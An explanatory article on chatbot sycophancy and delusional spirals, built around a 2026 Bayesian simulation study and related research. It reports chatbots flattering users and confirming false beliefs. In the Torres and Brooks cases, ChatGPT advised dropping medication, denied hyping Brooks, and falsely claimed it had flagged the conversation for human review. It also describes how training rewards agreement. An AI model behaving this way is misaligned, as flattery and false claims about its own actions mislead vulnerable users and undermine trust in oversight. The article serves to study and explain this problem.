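# Why warning users about chatbot sycophancy does not fully protect them: the MIT and University of Washington model of delusional spirals

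## Sycophantic chatbots, delusional spirals and the idea of warning users

A sycophantic chatbot is biased towards agreeing with and validating what the user says. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used computer simulations to test whether knowing about this bias protects people from it. The warned users in the simulations reasoned perfectly and knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. They became certain of a falsehood far less often than unwarned users did. But when 10 to 50 percent of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, they still became certain of a falsehood more often than they did with an impartial chatbot.

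Kartik Chandra and Jonathan Ragan-Kelley work at MIT's computer science laboratory, Joshua Tenenbaum in MIT's department of brain and cognitive sciences, and Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington. Their paper appeared in February 2026, after a year of news reports about people who came to believe outlandish things after talking to chatbots for days or weeks. Public discussion often blamed the chatbots' sycophancy. If that is right, warning users about sycophancy seems like an easy and sensible remedy.

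### Why chatbots agree too much

The bias comes largely from training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's replies and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. People often give high ratings to replies that agree with them, so this rewards agreement as well as accuracy and usefulness. According to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in 2023 that models tuned this way were easily swayed, repeated users' errors and gave answers that fitted users' beliefs.

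In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT so flattering that users complained, and the company reversed it within days. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, was that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The problem has continued since that update. In 2026 Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the results on his blog. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of all the conversations, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

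### What a delusional spiral is

Chandra and colleagues use "delusional spiraling" to describe how long conversations with a chatbot lead a user to high confidence in an outlandish belief. In their simulations, the term refers more narrowly to a rise during the conversation in the probability the user assigns to the false answer to a question.

The suspected mechanism is a feedback loop. A user voices a half-formed suspicion and the chatbot affirms it. The user, now a little more confident, voices it again or goes further, and the chatbot affirms that too. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes the same pattern in real transcripts. It adds that the chatbot sometimes helps build up the imagined world, and that it offers none of the resistance a friend or therapist typically would.

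The transcripts come from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers found markers of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages. Because they studied only users who reported harm, we cannot tell from this figure how much more sycophancy these people encountered than other users do.

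"Delusion" is also a clinical word. Moore and colleagues quote the standard American psychiatric manual, which defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in response to conflicting evidence. The simulated users of Chandra and colleagues always respond to evidence, so they can be confidently wrong but not deluded in that sense. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" to the popular "AI psychosis" because psychosis also covers symptoms such as hallucinations and disorganised speech.

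Nobody knows how common such spirals are. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people affected, and at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) puts that at about 560,000 of 800 million users. The estimate includes people with symptoms from any cause, so it does not measure how many people chatbots have harmed.

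### Two users who came to suspect flattery

In May 2025, Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice, began discussing with it the idea that the world is a computer simulation. His story appeared in The New York Times and then in The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). When these conversations began, Torres did not know that ChatGPT tended to flatter its users or could make things up, according to a passage of the Times report quoted by the technology writer John Gruber (2025). Within a week he believed that he was living in a false universe and had to unplug his mind from it. On ChatGPT's advice, he gave up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine, took more ketamine and cut off his friends and family.

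Torres eventually challenged the chatbot. According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* (2025), ChatGPT responded with a confession of lying and manipulation, and Torres then came to believe that he had to protect the system's "morality". The spiral continued despite his suspicion because the confession led him to a new belief.

Gruber objects that the Times showed only that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions, not that it caused them. Torres was already taking several psychoactive drugs, and he raised the simulation idea himself. This is a fair complaint about the newspaper's framing, but it doesn't count against the feedback loop, in which the user brings the first suspicion and the chatbot's agreement strengthens it.

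Much more is known about Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from near Toronto, because he gave reporters his entire chat history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times investigation, reports that the conversation took 300 hours over 21 days. It began on 6 May 2025 with a question about pi. When Brooks said that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called the observation "incredibly insightful". He soon believed that he had founded a new kind of mathematics, that it could break the encryption protecting global payments, and that he had to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and called the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

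Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and sometimes he asked whether it was flattering him. *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”*, by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, quotes an exchange in which he asked, "You're not just hyping me up, right?" and ChatGPT denied it. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that on 13 May Brooks asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop. Around 17 May he told it that it had become a "hype man". ChatGPT cheerfully agreed, which comforted him for a moment, and he carried on for about another week, during which he came to think that the chatbot was close to sentient and that the two of them had decoded a signal from space.

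Information from elsewhere ended the episode. Brooks had already tried his theory on Google's chatbot Gemini, which replied that if the theory were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein. He later realised that his questions had been leading, so on 24 May he asked Gemini again, this time with a neutral hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero. He then spent half an hour carrying each chatbot's arguments to the other until ChatGPT conceded.

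Even an expert found ChatGPT's replies hard to dismiss. After Brooks recognized the delusion, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it had no means of doing. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read the whole transcript. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the claims were so convincing he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability.

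Chandra and colleagues ask why both men in these cases kept spiraling after they came to suspect their chatbot of sycophancy. Two cases prove little about warnings in general. People who notice the flattery and stop chatting don't make the news, so the reports over-represent those for whom suspicion failed. Also, neither man was warned at the start, and each became suspicious only when he already had a great deal invested in his belief.

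It is also unclear how well either man was reasoning at the time. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chats, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Jutla and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists, caution that people with no psychiatric history may still have had an unrecognised vulnerability. Torres and Brooks may have failed to act on their suspicion because they were ill, exhausted or unwilling to give up a thrilling idea. It is also possible that such suspicion protects people less than it seems to, even when they reason without mistakes.

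### The argument for warning users

The awareness campaign that Chandra and colleagues have in mind could consist of journalism, public service messages or warnings that regulators require on AI products. Intuitively, such a campaign should protect users. A warned user knows that a chatbot may agree with her whether or not she is right. When its replies keep siding with whatever she has just said, she concludes that it is sycophantic and gives its agreement less weight. Agreement she discounts this way cannot make her certain, so she may learn nothing from the conversation, but she will not end it convinced of something false.

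The argument depends on what the notice tells the user. An AI disclosure, which informs users that they are talking to an AI and not a person, gives them no reason to distrust agreement in particular. Brooks had a somewhat more useful notice, since fine print under every conversation stated that ChatGPT can make mistakes. But a mistake could either support or contradict what a user believes, while sycophantic errors support it. Only a sycophancy warning, which states that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong, tells them which replies to distrust.

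Even then, each step could fail. She might not be able to tell a sycophantic chatbot from an honest one that agrees with her because she is right. She might detect some sycophancy but underestimate it. And if she gives agreement less weight, she may still give it some, so small amounts of misplaced confidence can add up over a hundred replies. Testing whether they do requires a rule for how much weight a reply deserves.

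### Bayes' rule and the ideal reasoner

Bayes' rule is that rule. It is simplest when stated in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a user is undecided about an idea, so her odds are 1 to 1. The chatbot mentions a fact in the idea's favour. If such facts turn up 60 percent of the time when an idea like hers is sound and 40 percent of the time when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Her new odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent. A second, independent fact of the same strength raises the odds to 2.25 to 1, or about 69 percent. If the second fact had instead counted equally strongly against the idea, her odds would have returned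 to 1 to 1.

The user has to estimate the likelihoods herself, based on how she thinks the chatbot chooses its replies. If she assumes that it honestly reports whatever relevant fact it happens to have, a favourable reply has a ratio of 1.5. If she is sure that it would have sent a favourable reply whatever the truth, the reply is equally probable either way, so the ratio is 1 and her odds should not change. If she thinks the chatbot is sometimes honest and sometimes sycophantic, her ratio should be between 1 and 1.5, which matches the intuition that agreement from a flatterer is weaker evidence.

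An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary reasoner who applies Bayes' rule without error to every piece of evidence. She does not tire, forget, or believe things because she wants them to be true. But her starting assumptions can be wrong. If she assumes that a sycophantic chatbot is honest, she will reason correctly from a false premise.

No real person reasons like this, and Chandra and colleagues do not suggest that Torres or Brooks did. They model an ideal reasoner to separate the two explanations of why suspicion failed. Earlier researchers had used the same method to study echo chambers and political polarisation, and found that patterns that look like stubbornness or bias can arise among people who handle their evidence perfectly. If an ideal Bayesian who knows about sycophancy never became certain of a falsehood because of it, the problem would be how people use a warning, and clearer wording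 or better training might fix it. If she sometimes does, better reasoning cannot help her, because her reasoning is already ideal.

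## The model and what happens to users who are not warned

Chandra and colleagues model a conversation in which a user and a chatbot spend many rounds discussing one question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The unwarned user applies Bayes' rule perfectly but assumes that every reply is impartial, meaning that it truthfully reports one relevant fact picked at random. In each round, the chatbot either replies impartially or validates what she has just said. It does not aim to convince her of either answer, so any lasting conviction comes from the exchange itself.

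### One round of conversation

Suppose that vaccines are in fact safe and the user is unsure. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices a view. The model draws it at random from her current belief, so if she is 70 percent confident that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70 percent of the time. Say she writes, "I'm having doubts about the flu shot."
2. The chatbot privately sees two relevant facts, which Chandra and colleagues compare to the day's headlines. Today, a new study has found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child has had a severe allergic reaction after a flu shot.
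3. The chatbot picks a reply. An impartial reply reports one of the two headlines, each with a probability of one half. A sycophantic reply is whatever will most raise her confidence in the view she voiced. It could be the allergic reaction, which is true, or the claim that the study did find a link, which is false.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, treating the reply as an honest report. The next round starts from her new belief.

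A fabricating sycophant is a chatbot that may invent facts, while a truthful sycophant can only choose among true ones. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. At π = 0.8, the chatbot validates the user in about eight out of ten replies and is impartial in the rest.

The chatbot has no information about which answer is true, and its sycophancy favours whichever view the user expresses, true or false. If the user had said she doubted her parents' warnings about vaccines, a sycophantic reply would have reassured her that vaccines are safe.

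### The settings and the definition of a catastrophic spiral

The user starts with 50 percent confidence in each answer. Each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5, so a single fact is weak evidence, but many honestly reported facts together are strong evidence. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations, each 100 rounds long, at every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

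The researchers counted how many of these conversations contained a catastrophic spiral, meaning that the user reached at least 99 percent confidence in the false answer at some point in the 100 rounds, even if they later recovered. The threshold represents the confidence at which someone might act on a false belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment.

### False certainty with an impartial chatbot

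Even an impartial chatbot will occasionally mislead someone, because a run of true but unrepresentative facts can support the wrong answer. How often this happens is the baseline for judging the effect of sycophancy.

A reply is misleading if it supports the falsehood. As in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, each misleading reply multiplies the unwarned user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5, and each reply that supports the truth divides them by 1.5. Her belief therefore depends only on how many more misleading replies than other replies she has received. Confidence of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1. She needs a surplus of 12 misleading replies to reach it, since 11 gives odds of about 86 to 1 and 12 gives about 130 to 1.

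With an impartial chatbot, the surplus grows by one with probability 0.4 and shrinks by one with probability 0.6. Mathematicians call this a random walk, and a standard formula gives the chance that it ever reaches 12:

(0.4/0.6)¹² = (2/3)¹² ≈ 0.8 percent

The limit of 100 rounds lowers the chance to just under 0.7 percent. These figures follow from the model's equations, while Chandra and colleagues say only that the baseline rate in their simulations was very low but not quite zero.

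### How agreement feeds on itself

With a fabricating sycophant, the chance of a misleading reply depends on what the user already believes. Let q be her confidence in the falsehood. She voices the falsehood with probability q, and a sycophantic reply then supports it. An impartial reply supports it with probability 0.4, whatever she said. Together:

chance of a misleading reply = πq + 0.4(1 − π)

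When this chance is above one half, misleading replies outnumber the others on average and her belief tends to move further into error. Solving for q gives the tipping point:

q = 0.4 + 0.1/π

The tipping point is 52.5 percent confidence in the falsehood at π = 0.8 and 60 percent at π = 0.5. Below the tipping point, belief tends to move towards the truth.

An undecided user at π = 0.8 has a 48 percent chance of getting a misleading first reply. Such a reply raises her confidence in the falsehood to 60 percent, already past the tipping point, and her next reply then has a 56 percent chance of being misleading. A second misleading reply raises her confidence to 69 percent and the chance of another to 63 percent. By the time she is 99 percent confident, 87 percent of replies support her error. If the first reply instead supports the truth, the chance that the next one is misleading drops to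 40 percent and keeps falling as she becomes more confident in the truth. The first few replies therefore strongly influence what she ends up believing, even though each is about as likely to be misleading as not.

Lower sycophancy rates leave more room for recovery. At π = 0.5, one misleading reply takes an undecided user exactly to the tipping point, and a second takes her past it. At π = 0.2, the tipping point is 90 percent confidence, which requires a surplus of six misleading replies. When π is below one sixth, there is no tipping point, because the formula gives a value above 100 percent. Impartial replies then move the user towards the truth whatever she believes.

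Even so, a sycophantic chatbot pulls users toward the truth less strongly than an impartial one does. At π = 0.1, the chance of a misleading reply rises from 41 percent for an undecided user to almost 46 percent for one who is nearly certain of the falsehood. A chance run of misleading replies therefore moves users further toward the falsehood before later replies move them back. If conversations could continue forever, about 3.3 percent of users would reach 99 percent confidence in the falsehood at some point, compared with 0.8 percent for an impartial chatbot.

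Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, found a comparable threshold in a model with different assumptions. Their user tends to return to her usual view, but a feedback term pushes against this tendency. The term is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes her and how much she enjoys flattery. If the feedback is weak, she returns to her usual view. Above a critical strength, she can settle into either of two stable convictions, one of them false, and a small initial leaning can decide which. The equations are not fitted to data from real people, so they cannot show whether human belief has such a threshold. But the result suggests that the threshold is not specific to Chandra and colleagues' model.

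### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues found that catastrophic spirals became more common as the sycophancy rate, π, rose. The increase over the impartial baseline was already statistically significant at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of users became certain of the falsehood. In a plot of ten conversations at π = 0.8, some users quickly became confident of the truth and others of the falsehood.

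The rate reaches one half at π = 1 because the chatbot's replies never depend on the facts. It supports whatever the user says, and an undecided user is equally likely to voice either answer first. Chandra and colleagues attribute the outcome to the opinion she first expresses. That opinion influences the outcome but doesn't determine it, since she may voice the other view in the next round. By the model's equations, she ends up certain of the answer she voiced first about 74 percent of the time.

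In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) reprogrammed the model and ran 5,000 conversations of 50 rounds at each sycophancy rate. In this version, 44.5 percent of unwarned users became certain of the falsehood at π = 0.8 and 50.6 percent at π = 1. Halving the conversations to 25 rounds made little difference at these rates because the feedback works quickly.

A fabricating sycophant both validates the user and makes things up. To separate these effects, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that, with probability π, makes up a random claim about one of the two facts, regardless of what the user believes, and otherwise replies impartially. This chatbot still spreads false information, but it is no more likely to support a false belief because the user holds it.

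The random fabricator also caused catastrophic spirals, but the sycophant caused significantly more at every sycophancy rate above zero. The paper plots the rates of catastrophic spirals as curves. The table gives approximate values calculated from the model's equations for 100-round conversations.

| π | Chance that the first reply is misleading (both chatbots) | Tipping point (sycophant only) | Catastrophic spirals with the random fabricator | Catastrophic spirals with the fabricating sycophant |
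|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | none | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 60% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 52.5% | 14% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 23% | 50% |

The two chatbots are equally likely to mislead an undecided user in their first reply. After that, the random fabricator's probability of misleading her stays constant, while the sycophant's rises or falls with her belief. This alone accounts for the difference between the last two columns. Within the model, therefore, sycophancy causes more false certainty than fabrication alone does.

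### How much depends on the starting belief

Chandra and colleagues describe their settings as arbitrary but plausible. They report that catastrophic spirals are less frequent when the user starts out more confident of the truth or the threshold for certainty is stricter, but that the relative patterns between conditions stay the same.

If the threshold were 99.9 percent, a user would need a surplus of 18 misleading replies to reach it. That would cut the impartial baseline to below 0.1 percent but hardly affect the rate at π = 0.8, because users so far past the tipping point rarely turn back.

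The starting belief matters much more. At π = 0.8, a user who begins with 60 percent confidence in the falsehood has about a 66 percent chance of a catastrophic spiral. The chance falls to about 23 percent for a user who begins at 40 percent, and to about 0.2 percent for one who begins at 12 percent, because the chatbot mostly validates that user's correct view. The high rates in the simulations therefore apply to people who already find the false answer about as plausible as the true one. Most people would think it far less likely than not that they live in a false universe, and the model predicts that a sycophantic chatbot would usually confirm their disbelief.

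### A milder sycophant and an experiment with people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analysed a less extreme kind of sycophancy. Their chatbot produces the sort of evidence the user would see if her stated hypothesis were true. In the vaccine example, a user who voices fear would get an alarming headline 60 percent of the time and a reassuring one 40 percent, even though vaccines are safe. Like the unwarned user, she treats each reply as unbiased evidence about the world.

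Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief in each hypothesis across many such users does not change. Suppose a user is 60 percent confident that vaccines are dangerous. She voices that view 60 percent of the time, so her chance of getting an alarming headline is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. An alarming headline raises her confidence to 69 percent, and a reassuring one lowers it to 50 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, these two confidence levels average 60 percent, her starting confidence.

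Each user's belief drifts towards certainty in one hypothesis or another, so the group grows more confident without getting any closer to the truth. With two possible answers and users who initially consider them equally likely, half the users would eventually become convinced of the false one, as they do in Chandra and colleagues' model at π = 1.

They then tested the prediction on 557 people recruited online. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and received a new sequence from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. A third version drew on a list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess. A fourth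 had no instructions about which sequences to choose, and a fifth had instructions to praise the participant's thinking.

Among participants who received random sequences, the closest equivalent to impartial replies, 29.5 percent found the rule. The share was 14.1 percent with the disconfirming chatbot, 8.4 percent with the confirming one and 5.9 percent with the default one. Average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 points with the default one, but fell by 56.8 points with random sequences. Ordinary chatbot behaviour thus had much the same effect as deliberate confirmation. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since 11.8 percent of participants found the rule with the chatbot instructed to praise them, twice the share with the default one.

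The experiment supports the prediction about confidence more firmly than the one about discovery, because the difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots was not statistically significant. More participants dropped out before giving a final confidence rating in the random condition (16.1 percent) than in the confirming one (1.8 percent), which could distort the comparison of confidence between those two groups. The task was also a number puzzle that takes about five minutes, so the results may not apply to beliefs that people have held for weeks.

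### How closely real conversations fit the model

To judge which simulated sycophancy rates are realistic, Chandra and colleagues cite tests by Fanous and colleagues (2025), which they say put π at 50 to 70 percent for a range of leading chatbots. Batista and Griffiths report the same tests in more detail. The chatbots were sycophantic in 58.2 percent of cases but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 percent. The larger figure is closer to the model's definition, since a sycophantic reply in the model can validate a user who is right. The smaller figure would put π just below one sixth, where the tipping point disappears. Both figures come from medical and mathematical questions, so they may not carry over to long personal conversations.

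In the chat logs of 19 harmed users that Moore and colleagues studied, the median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven rounds. No simulated user could reach 99 percent confidence in seven rounds, because she needs at least 12 misleading replies. But the logs average more than 20,000 messages per person, so if beliefs carry over from one conversation to the next, 100 rounds is comparatively little use.

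In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the feedback loop itself in chat logs from 19 such users. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then compared two statistical models of how earlier messages affect later ones. One allowed influence in both directions, and the other left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The two-way model fitted the logs significantly better, so a chatbot's delusional messages helped predict the user's next messages even after accounting for what the user had already said. This is evidence for a loop but not proof, because something outside the chats, such as a worsening illness, could have affected the pattern.

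The simulated chatbot has no memory and responds only to the view the user has just voiced. In the logs of real conversations, however, the largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 percent of their messages and users in 15.3 percent of theirs. A real chatbot may keep endorsing a false idea after the user has stopped voicing it, which would make a spiral harder to leave than the model implies.

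Another difference works in the opposite direction. Mehta and colleagues estimate that a chatbot message loses half its influence on the user in less than one user turn. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian who never forgets, so a misleading reply from the first round still counts just as much in the hundredth.

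## What a warning changes: how a warned user discounts agreement

To model an awareness campaign, Chandra and colleagues gave the simulated user a better understanding of the chatbot and changed nothing else. She still starts undecided, voices a view drawn from her current belief and applies Bayes' rule without error. But she no longer assumes that every reply is impartial. Before a reply changes her belief, she considers how likely the chatbot was to send it regardless of the truth.

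### What the warned user knows

The warned user knows that the chatbot's replies may be impartial or sycophantic, and she knows how it chooses each kind. She also knows that it may invent a fact to please her, and how much weight an honestly reported fact deserves.

The warned user does not know the sycophancy rate, π. She begins with a uniform prior, treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, so her initial best guess is 0.5. She assumes the rate stays the same throughout the conversation and revises her estimate after each reply.

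She also doesn't know which replies are sycophantic. A headline about a child's severe allergic reaction looks the same whether the chatbot picked it at random, chose it to please her or made it up. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) calls a learner in her position "source-blind" because she sees the information but not how it came about, while a "source-aware" learner sees both.

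The simulated user has the equivalent of a full technical description of the chatbot, with only one number missing. Real warnings convey much less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a banner telling people that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A reader learns the direction of the bias from this banner, but not how the chatbot selects its replies, whether it makes things up, or how informative an honest reply would be.

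### The hierarchy of chatbots and users

Chandra and colleagues define the warned user by building up four levels, each of which reasons about the one below it:

- Level 0 is a purely impartial chatbot. It reports a random fact and does not reason about the user at all.
- Level 1 is the unwarned user, who interprets every reply as if it came from the level 0 chatbot.
- Level 2 is the sycophantic chatbot, which works out what would most validate the level 1 user.
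- Level 3 is the warned user, who interprets every reply as possibly coming from the level 2 chatbot.

The sycophantic chatbot therefore always chooses its replies for an unwarned user, even when the actual user has been warned. This matters little for a fabricating sycophant, since a reply that supports the user's view is the most validating one whether or not she has been warned. But the chatbot also does nothing to counter a warned user's suspicion, and never disagrees just to look honest, as a cunning human flatterer might.

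The hierarchy comes from research on how people infer what speakers leave unstated. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) models a listener, Bob, who has recited a poem and asks Ann what she thought of it. Bob knows that Ann may want to be informative, kind or both, and he starts with a uniform prior over how much weight she gives to each. If Ann calls the poem amazing, Bob can't tell whether it is excellent or she is just being nice. If she calls it terrible, he can conclude that it probably is terrible and that kindness was not her main concern. The warned user has the same problem in every round, so she gives the chatbot's agreement less weight than its disagreement.

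### How much agreement is worth when the rate is known

The discount is easiest to see if we first suppose the warned user knows π. The figures that follow are implied by Chandra and colleagues' equations but don't appear in their paper.

Say that π is 0.5 and she voices the fear that vaccines are dangerous. If she is right, the chatbot can agree with her in two ways. Half the time it is sycophantic and agrees automatically. The other half it is impartial, and the fact it picks supports her 60 percent of the time. Her chance of hearing agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80 percent. If she is wrong, the same sum with 40 percent in place of 60 gives 70 percent. Agreement is thus only slightly more probable if she is right, and its likelihood ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14. For any sycophancy rate:

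likelihood ratio of agreement = (0.6 + 0.4π) / (0.4 + 0.6π)

This ratio equals 1.5 for an impartial chatbot, 1.31 at π = 0.2 and 1.05 at π = 0.8. At π = 1 it is 1, so she learns nothing from the chatbot's agreement. The ratio is never below 1 at any known rate of sycophancy, so agreement is never a reason for her to think that she is wrong.

Sycophancy makes contradictions rarer but no weaker as evidence. A fabricating sycophant can always find or invent something that supports her, so only an impartial reply can contradict her. The chance of a contradiction is 0.6(1 − π) if she is wrong and 0.4(1 − π) if she is right. The factor (1 − π) cancels, so a contradiction favours the other answer by a likelihood ratio of 1.5 at every rate below 1. She needs about three agreements to offset one contradiction at π = 0.5, and about nine at π = 0.8.

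People seem able to make this kind of adjustment, at least in simple cases. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) presents a Bayesian model of politically biased sources with the same structure, in which an impartial source reports what it believes to be true and a fully biased one supports its own side regardless. Young and de-Wit showed 145 people short dialogues in which one character passes on what a source has said about a new government policy, and asked them to estimate what the listener should now believe. As the model predicted, a claim that went against the source's usual side moved estimates more than one that fitted it, though the difference was slightly larger than predicted. The model explained 95 percent of the variation in average belief across the experiment's conditions.

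Those participants had an easier task than the user of a sycophantic chatbot. They learned from the dialogues which party each source normally supported, and they were judging what somebody else should think about an invented country. A sycophantic chatbot favors whatever its user believes, so the claims she has to discount are always the ones that support her own opinion.

### Working out the truth and the sycophancy rate together

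The warned user does not know the chatbot's sycophancy rate, π, so she takes its agreement as some evidence that her view is right and some evidence that the chatbot is sycophantic. She treats each combination of an answer and a sycophancy rate as a separate hypothesis. After each reply, she uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the combinations that made the reply likely and lower that of the rest.

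When the chatbot first agrees with a warned user, the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.14, the same as if she knew its sycophancy rate, π, was 0.5, because 50 percent is her average guess. Her confidence in the view she voiced rises from 50 to 53 percent, while an unwarned user's would rise to 60. Her estimate of π also rises, from 50 to 56 percent. If the chatbot contradicts her instead, her confidence falls to 40 percent, as an unwarned user's would, and her estimate of π falls to 33 percent.

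From the second reply on, she also reconsiders the earlier ones. Suppose she voices the same view twice, and the chatbot first agrees and then contradicts her. An unwarned user ends up back at 50 percent, while the warned user ends up at 45 percent because the contradiction counts for more than the agreement did. The contradiction also changes her estimate of π, since it is a sign that the chatbot is sometimes honest, and this makes the earlier agreement a little more credible.

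Unbroken agreement has the opposite effect. The table, calculated from the model's equations, shows what happens if she keeps voicing one view and the chatbot agrees every time.

| Agreements in a row | Unwarned user's confidence in her view | Warned user's confidence in her view | Warned user's estimate of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 53% | 56% |
| 5 | 88% | 59% | 72% |
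| 10 | 98% | 60% | 82% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 60% | 90% |

A fixed discount would protect her less. If she were sure that π was 0.5, each agreement would multiply her odds by 1.14, and ten would raise her confidence to 79 percent. Because she is unsure, she also infers from the same ten agreements that the chatbot is more sycophantic than she had thought, so she gives less weight to all of them, including the first.

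The warned user in the model learns whom to trust differently from how people normally do. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that people revise their opinion of a source according to how expected its claims are, and that this opinion in turn affects how far they believe it. In both of the Bayesian models they examined, a source gains credibility by saying something the listener already considers likely. That makes sense when the source doesn't know what the listener thinks. But the chatbot has just heard what the user thinks, so in a run like the one in the table, each agreement lowers the warned user's trust in it. A real user who judged sources in the usual way would trust a sycophantic chatbot more with every reply.

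### Why agreement alone never takes her past 60 percent

The warned user's confidence in the table stops rising at 60 percent, and it would stay there after a thousand agreements. To find the likelihood ratio of a run of *n* agreements, we average the chance of such a run over all the values of π, once on the assumption that her view is right and once on the assumption that it is wrong. Dividing the first average by the second gives:

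likelihood ratio of *n* agreements = 1.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − 0.4ⁿ⁺¹)

The fraction after the 1.5 is always below 1 but approaches it as the run gets longer, so the ratio approaches 1.5 without reaching it. Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60 percent. Even an endless run of agreement is no stronger evidence to her than one fact from an honest source.

Whether the user is right or wrong, a long run of replies that never contradict her is likely only if the chatbot almost never replies impartially. If she is wrong, an impartial reply contradicts her 60 percent of the time instead of 40 percent, so π, the rate of sycophantic replies, has to be even closer to 1 for the run to be likely. The range of rates that could plausibly have produced the run is therefore 1.5 times as wide if she is right, which is the only advantage her view still has.

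The ceiling holds even if the chatbot sometimes contradicts her, as long as she always voices the same view. If she always says vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot agrees 80 percent of the time, she could be right with π equal to one half, or wrong with π equal to two thirds. Both combinations predict 80 percent agreement, so she could continue for years without finding out which is correct.

*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in news that passes from person to person and sometimes changes on the way. If a listener does not know how often messages change, what she hears could fit one state of the world with one set of error rates, or the opposite state with slightly different rates. When the chains of people are long, she could not tell which explanation is right even with infinitely many chains. Hearing from sources at different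 distances helps if she can keep track of which is which, because the two explanations then lead to different predictions.

The warned user can get a similar advantage by voicing the other view. If vaccines are dangerous and π is one half, the chatbot should agree 70 percent of the time when she says that they are safe. If they are safe and π is two thirds, it should agree 87 percent of the time. In the model she makes this comparison without planning to, because a user who is 60 percent confident of one view still voices the other in 40 percent of rounds. If the chatbot contradicts her when she does, that supports her favoured view at full strength and can raise her confidence above 60 percent. Contradictions can also mislead her, because two in five impartial facts point to the falsehood.

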